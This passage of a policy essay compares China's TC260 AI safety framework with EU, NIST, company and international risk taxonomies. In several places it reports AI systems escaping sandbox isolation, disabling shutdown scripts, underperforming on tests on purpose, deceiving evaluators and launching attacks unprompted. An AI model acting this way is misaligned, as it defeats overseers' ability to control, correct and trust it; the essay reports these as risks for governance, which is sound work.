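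The most original entry is the risk that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. TC260 thinks that, in severe cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. This stretches the idea of an application risk, because the user may have only assigned a task.

### The matching safeguards

TC260 traces autonomous attacks to poor constraints on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and poor real-time monitoring. Under these conditions, an agent that can use a network, run programs and change files may carry out real operations based on faulty reasoning. The remedies follow from these weaknesses and fit the risk far better than the 2024 measure for cyberattacks did. TC260 also includes an appendix with a risk management framework for agents, which is about nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length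 of the appendix on grading.

In a regulatory sandbox, the authorities let a company test a new product under supervision and within limits. Engineers also use the word "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, which serves a different purpose. TC260 wants the regulatory sandbox to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and to leave room for developers to make mistakes and correct them. That is sensible if a product's mistakes stay inside the trial. For an agent with access to the open internet, the regulator would also need technical isolation, and TC260's own examples show models breaking out of such isolation.

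In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes testing that would combine companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, says in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

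Both experts work for bodies that helped write version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice. Li's praise for the framework is therefore unsurprising, but Wang's admission deserves some weight. Layered evaluation can't do much if the tests don't yet exist.

### Whether cyberspace and the real world are still separate

Four risks show how far TC260 has moved from its original categories:

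| Risk | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyberspace risk, with cyber weapons under real-world risks | Warning that open models make "malicious models" easier to train | Separate heading on cybersecurity, including attacks that agents start themselves |
| Infrastructure failure | Real-world risk, under key sectors | Risk grading for sector regulators to adapt | Failures that spread between connected machines; large cyber incidents without warning |
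| Weapons misuse | Real-world risk; exclusion of sensitive training data | Explanation of how training data and retrieval supply the knowledge | Call in the opening principles for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks |
| Loss of control | Ethical risk, last on the list | Derivative risk; new principle and circuit breakers | Present in all three layers |

Loss of control has spread more widely across the framework's categories than any other risk. In version 3.0, TC260 lists a model's unexpected behaviour as an inherent risk, an agent's unprompted attack as an application risk, and escape from human control as a derivative risk. This repetition is easier to defend than most of the overlaps in version 1.0 because the three entries describe a flaw, an incident and a possible long-term result.

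In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says that AI has sharply increased the automation, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks, and that risks from cyberspace are spreading into the physical world as AI becomes more closely connected to it. Wen calls this a structural shift, arguing that people used to project real-world activities onto cyberspace, whereas AI agents' actions in virtual space now have tangible effects outside it.

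Wen makes the change sound more sudden than it was. Hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015 without any AI agents, and TC260 listed external attacks as a cause of failures in key sectors in version 1.0. Agents make it easier for harm to cross from cyberspace into the real world, because a company that gives an agent control of equipment has built the connection itself.

The grid company from the earlier example might replace its dispatch system with an agent that calls a weather service to forecast demand. If an attacker tampered with the service's answers, the agent could cut generation and leave part of the city without power. Under the 2024 scheme, the countermeasures would depend on whether an analyst classified this as a cyberspace risk or a real-world risk. But the company would need both kinds. It would have to check the tools the agent calls, and it would need dispatchers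 who could take over when those checks failed. The two categories still help describe where harm begins and ends up, but they are a poor way to choose between safeguards.

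## How Western taxonomies sort the same risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts application risks by where the harm appears. Western schemes mostly sort them by what people use a system for, what a model can do, or whether somebody intended the harm. The two approaches cover many of the same dangers, but the sorting affects who has to act and when. A grid operator can look up a rule about power grids, whereas a developer usually has to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

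### Sorting by use

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies most AI systems by their use and bans some uses. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without a person's consent start on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against attack.

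These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation that postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

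Sorting by use suits an operator like the grid company in the earlier example. The company knows what its system does, so it can work out its duties without testing everything the underlying model can do. Those duties can still be disputed, because a system that decides how much each power station generates may not count as a "safety component".

This approach handles misuse badly, because companies don't sell chatbots for harmful purposes such as making nerve agents. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

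### Sorting by what a model can do

A voluntary code explains how companies can meet those extra duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
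- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The examples include major accidents, failures in critical sectors, privacy violations and false content.

For each of the four named risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one beyond what the model can already do. For example, a biological tier might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The company then tests the model, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or restrict the model and assess it again. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explains that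 the company repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

The Code also separates risks from their sources, much as TC260 separates application risks from inherent ones. It lists hallucination and bias as model "propensities" that could contribute to a systemic risk. Other sources include the number of users, the degree of autonomy and access to physical systems, which are similar to the three factors in TC260's risk grading.

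AI companies were using capability thresholds before the Code existed. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind builds its policy around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of that policy, and the company updated it in April 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code.

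Capability thresholds give a developer a point at which to stop or add protection, but they miss failures by less capable systems. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes models that succeed at something people don't want from models that fail at something people do want. Thresholds catch the first kind, but a mediocre model that gives a hospital wrong diagnoses might never reach a threshold. A more capable model might well be safer in that role.

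### Lists and causes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a simpler approach in its generative AI profile of July 2024, which lists twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
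- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

(*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives thirteen risks and over 400 suggested actions, but those figures belong to the April 2024 draft.)

A company can use the list as a checklist, but the order is alphabetical, so it doesn't indicate severity. Loss of control has no entry. The closest is "human-AI configuration", which covers problems such as over-reliance and emotional attachment. "Information security" includes both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. The two kinds of attack need different safeguards, as the mismatched entry for cyberattacks in TC260's 2024 table showed.

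The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by international experts led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks by cause. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the report's three groups. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

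Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. Controls on users can reduce malicious use, for example, but they won't stop a model from hallucinating. The hacked electricity system is harder to place, since the attacker meant to cause harm but succeeded only because the model was fragile. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for some forms of loss of control, since a model that disables its own off switch may be pursuing its goal competently.

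### Five harms across the schemes

| Scheme | AI-enabled hacking | Infrastructure failure | CBRN misuse | Deceptive content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese framework, version 1.0 | Cyberspace; cyber weapons under real-world | Real-world | Real-world | Cyberspace; cognitive warfare under cognitive | Ethical |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk rules for models | High-risk use | Systemic-risk rules for models | Transparency duties; bans on some manipulation | Systemic-risk rules for models; human oversight of high-risk uses |
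| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence | Example of a further risk to consider | CBRN | Harmful manipulation, if serious enough | Loss of control |
| NIST profile | Information security | No entry of its own | CBRN information or capabilities | Information integrity | No entry of its own |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunction, or malicious use if someone attacks | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malfunction |
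| Company frameworks | Capability threshold | Usually no threshold of its own | Capability threshold | Threshold at some companies | Threshold at some companies |

CBRN misuse is the easiest harm to classify because it nearly always involves a person deliberately using a capable model. Infrastructure failure is the hardest, and only the Chinese framework and the EU Act give it a clear category of its own, based on the sector where the AI operates. Someone who relied only on company thresholds could easily overlook an ordinary power grid breakdown.

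The classification of deceptive content varies with the size of the target. A cloned voice that fools one bank customer is a cyberspace risk under version 1.0 and a criminal use in the International AI Safety Report. It would be unlikely to count as harmful manipulation under the Code, which is concerned with large populations and important decision-makers. The EU deals with everyday deception mainly through transparency rules, and the European Commission says more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on AI-generated content. These rules are as weak against fraudsters as China's labelling standards.

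### What counts as harm

The taxonomies also disagree about what counts as a harm. In version 1.0, TC260 treats threats to "ideological security" as a risk of AI-generated content. None of the Western schemes aims to protect an official ideology, and the Code includes freedom of expression and information among the things that AI may endanger. A European assessor could therefore count a chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre as a harm, even though Chinese regulators want the chatbot to refuse.

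"Cognitive warfare" is closer to the European idea of harmful manipulation. Both involve influencing people on a large scale, and a network of social media bots could qualify as either. But TC260 emphasises interference in another country's affairs and social order, whereas Samwald and colleagues emphasise democratic processes and fundamental rights. A government's use of AI to manipulate its own citizens would fit the European definition much better.

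The sharpest disagreement is over foreign export restrictions. TC260 kept them as a supply chain risk in version 3.0, accusing "certain countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development. The United States defends its chip controls as a national security safeguard, and changing the categories would not resolve this disagreement.

The EU Act is built around fundamental rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to them. *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts this with three binding Chinese measures, on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI (2023). According to the paper, these measures classify risk mainly by a system's ability to shape political discourse. That describes much Chinese regulation fairly but is too narrow for TC260's framework. Version 3.0, for example, includes the risk that a model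 will damage a person's rights and interests by giving false information about them.

European policy also has commercial aims. The Code's stated objective begins with improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of AI, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and rights. TC260 similarly calls innovation and development the "first priority" in version 3.0.

### Legal force and thresholds

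The AI Act is the only one of these schemes that is itself law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand information, gain access to models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Signing the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't conclusively prove it.

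NIST's profile is voluntary guidance, which makes it the closest American counterpart to TC260's framework. The International AI Safety Report instead summarises evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*.

Company policies can be detailed, but the companies largely judge themselves. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 update an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The Code adds some outside pressure by requiring signatories to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and, before releasing a model, a report justifying that decision. They must also use independent evaluators in most cases.

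TC260's guidance has no comparable procedure behind it. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng argues that companies still have a commercial reason to follow version 3.0, because doing so can earn users' trust. That may persuade a company with a public reputation to protect, but it does little to restrain one that releases a model anonymously.

The schemes also differ in how precisely they define when a company must act. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a computing threshold but didn't give the number, whereas the EU Act does. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the Code lets companies define the finer tiers. Two developers could therefore set different limits for the same biological risk and both meet the requirement that tiers be measurable.

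China also sets numerical thresholds, but mainly for content, as in the 2025 standard for generative AI services. TC260's five risk levels don't include a comparable test for whether an AI system helps with weapons or hacking.

### Are the two sides converging?

The weapons entry in version 1.0 is the best evidence for convergence. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its potential to help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The order also covered models that could automatically discover and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Eleven months later, TC260's weapons entry used almost the same language about non-experts, weapons and automated cyberattacks.

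TC260 doesn't credit the order, but the resemblance is probably too close to be a coincidence. Borrowing would also explain why version 1.0 mentions automated hacking twice, since TC260 had its own entry on cyberattacks and the American definition already grouped cyber weapons with CBRN under "dual-use".

Chinese and European concerns about loss of control have become similar in some detail. In version 3.0, TC260 describes models that disable shutdown scripts or deliberately underperform in tests. The Code covers losing the ability to shut a model down and requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees consensus among developers on CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. All three now appear in TC260's framework.

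Chinese researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI went further than TC260 in a 2025 framework whose risk groups include misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. The framework also combines several sorting principles used elsewhere, since assessors consider where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible.

The lab applied the method to seven areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Three are familiar forms of misuse: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four are uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In each area, a "yellow line" gives early warning and a "red line" marks an intolerable level of risk. These lines resemble Western companies' thresholds far more than they resemble TC260's five levels.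 An updated assessment with the same title, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), covers five areas.

Some of this similarity comes from researchers who work together. Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, sits on the steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) with Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The contributors take part as individuals, so their agreement doesn't commit any government. But it does show that a Chinese laboratory can have more in common with a European code than with its own country's standards committee.

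The West also has no single position for China to converge on. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but Chinese guidance kept using its language about weapons. *Bounding the Black Box* describes a US federal shift towards competitiveness and innovation, with no binding federal AI legislation as of early 2026.

The case for convergence is therefore strong for the most extreme dangers but weak for regulation as a whole. Chinese and European officials can agree that a model shouldn't help terrorists make a pathogen while disagreeing about whether it may criticise the government. Even on pathogens, the Code requires signatories to test their models and hold back those with unacceptable risks, while TC260 has yet to define a capability level that would trigger the same response. The risk-grading standard it is developing would be an obvious place to define one, and it could start from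 Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines.
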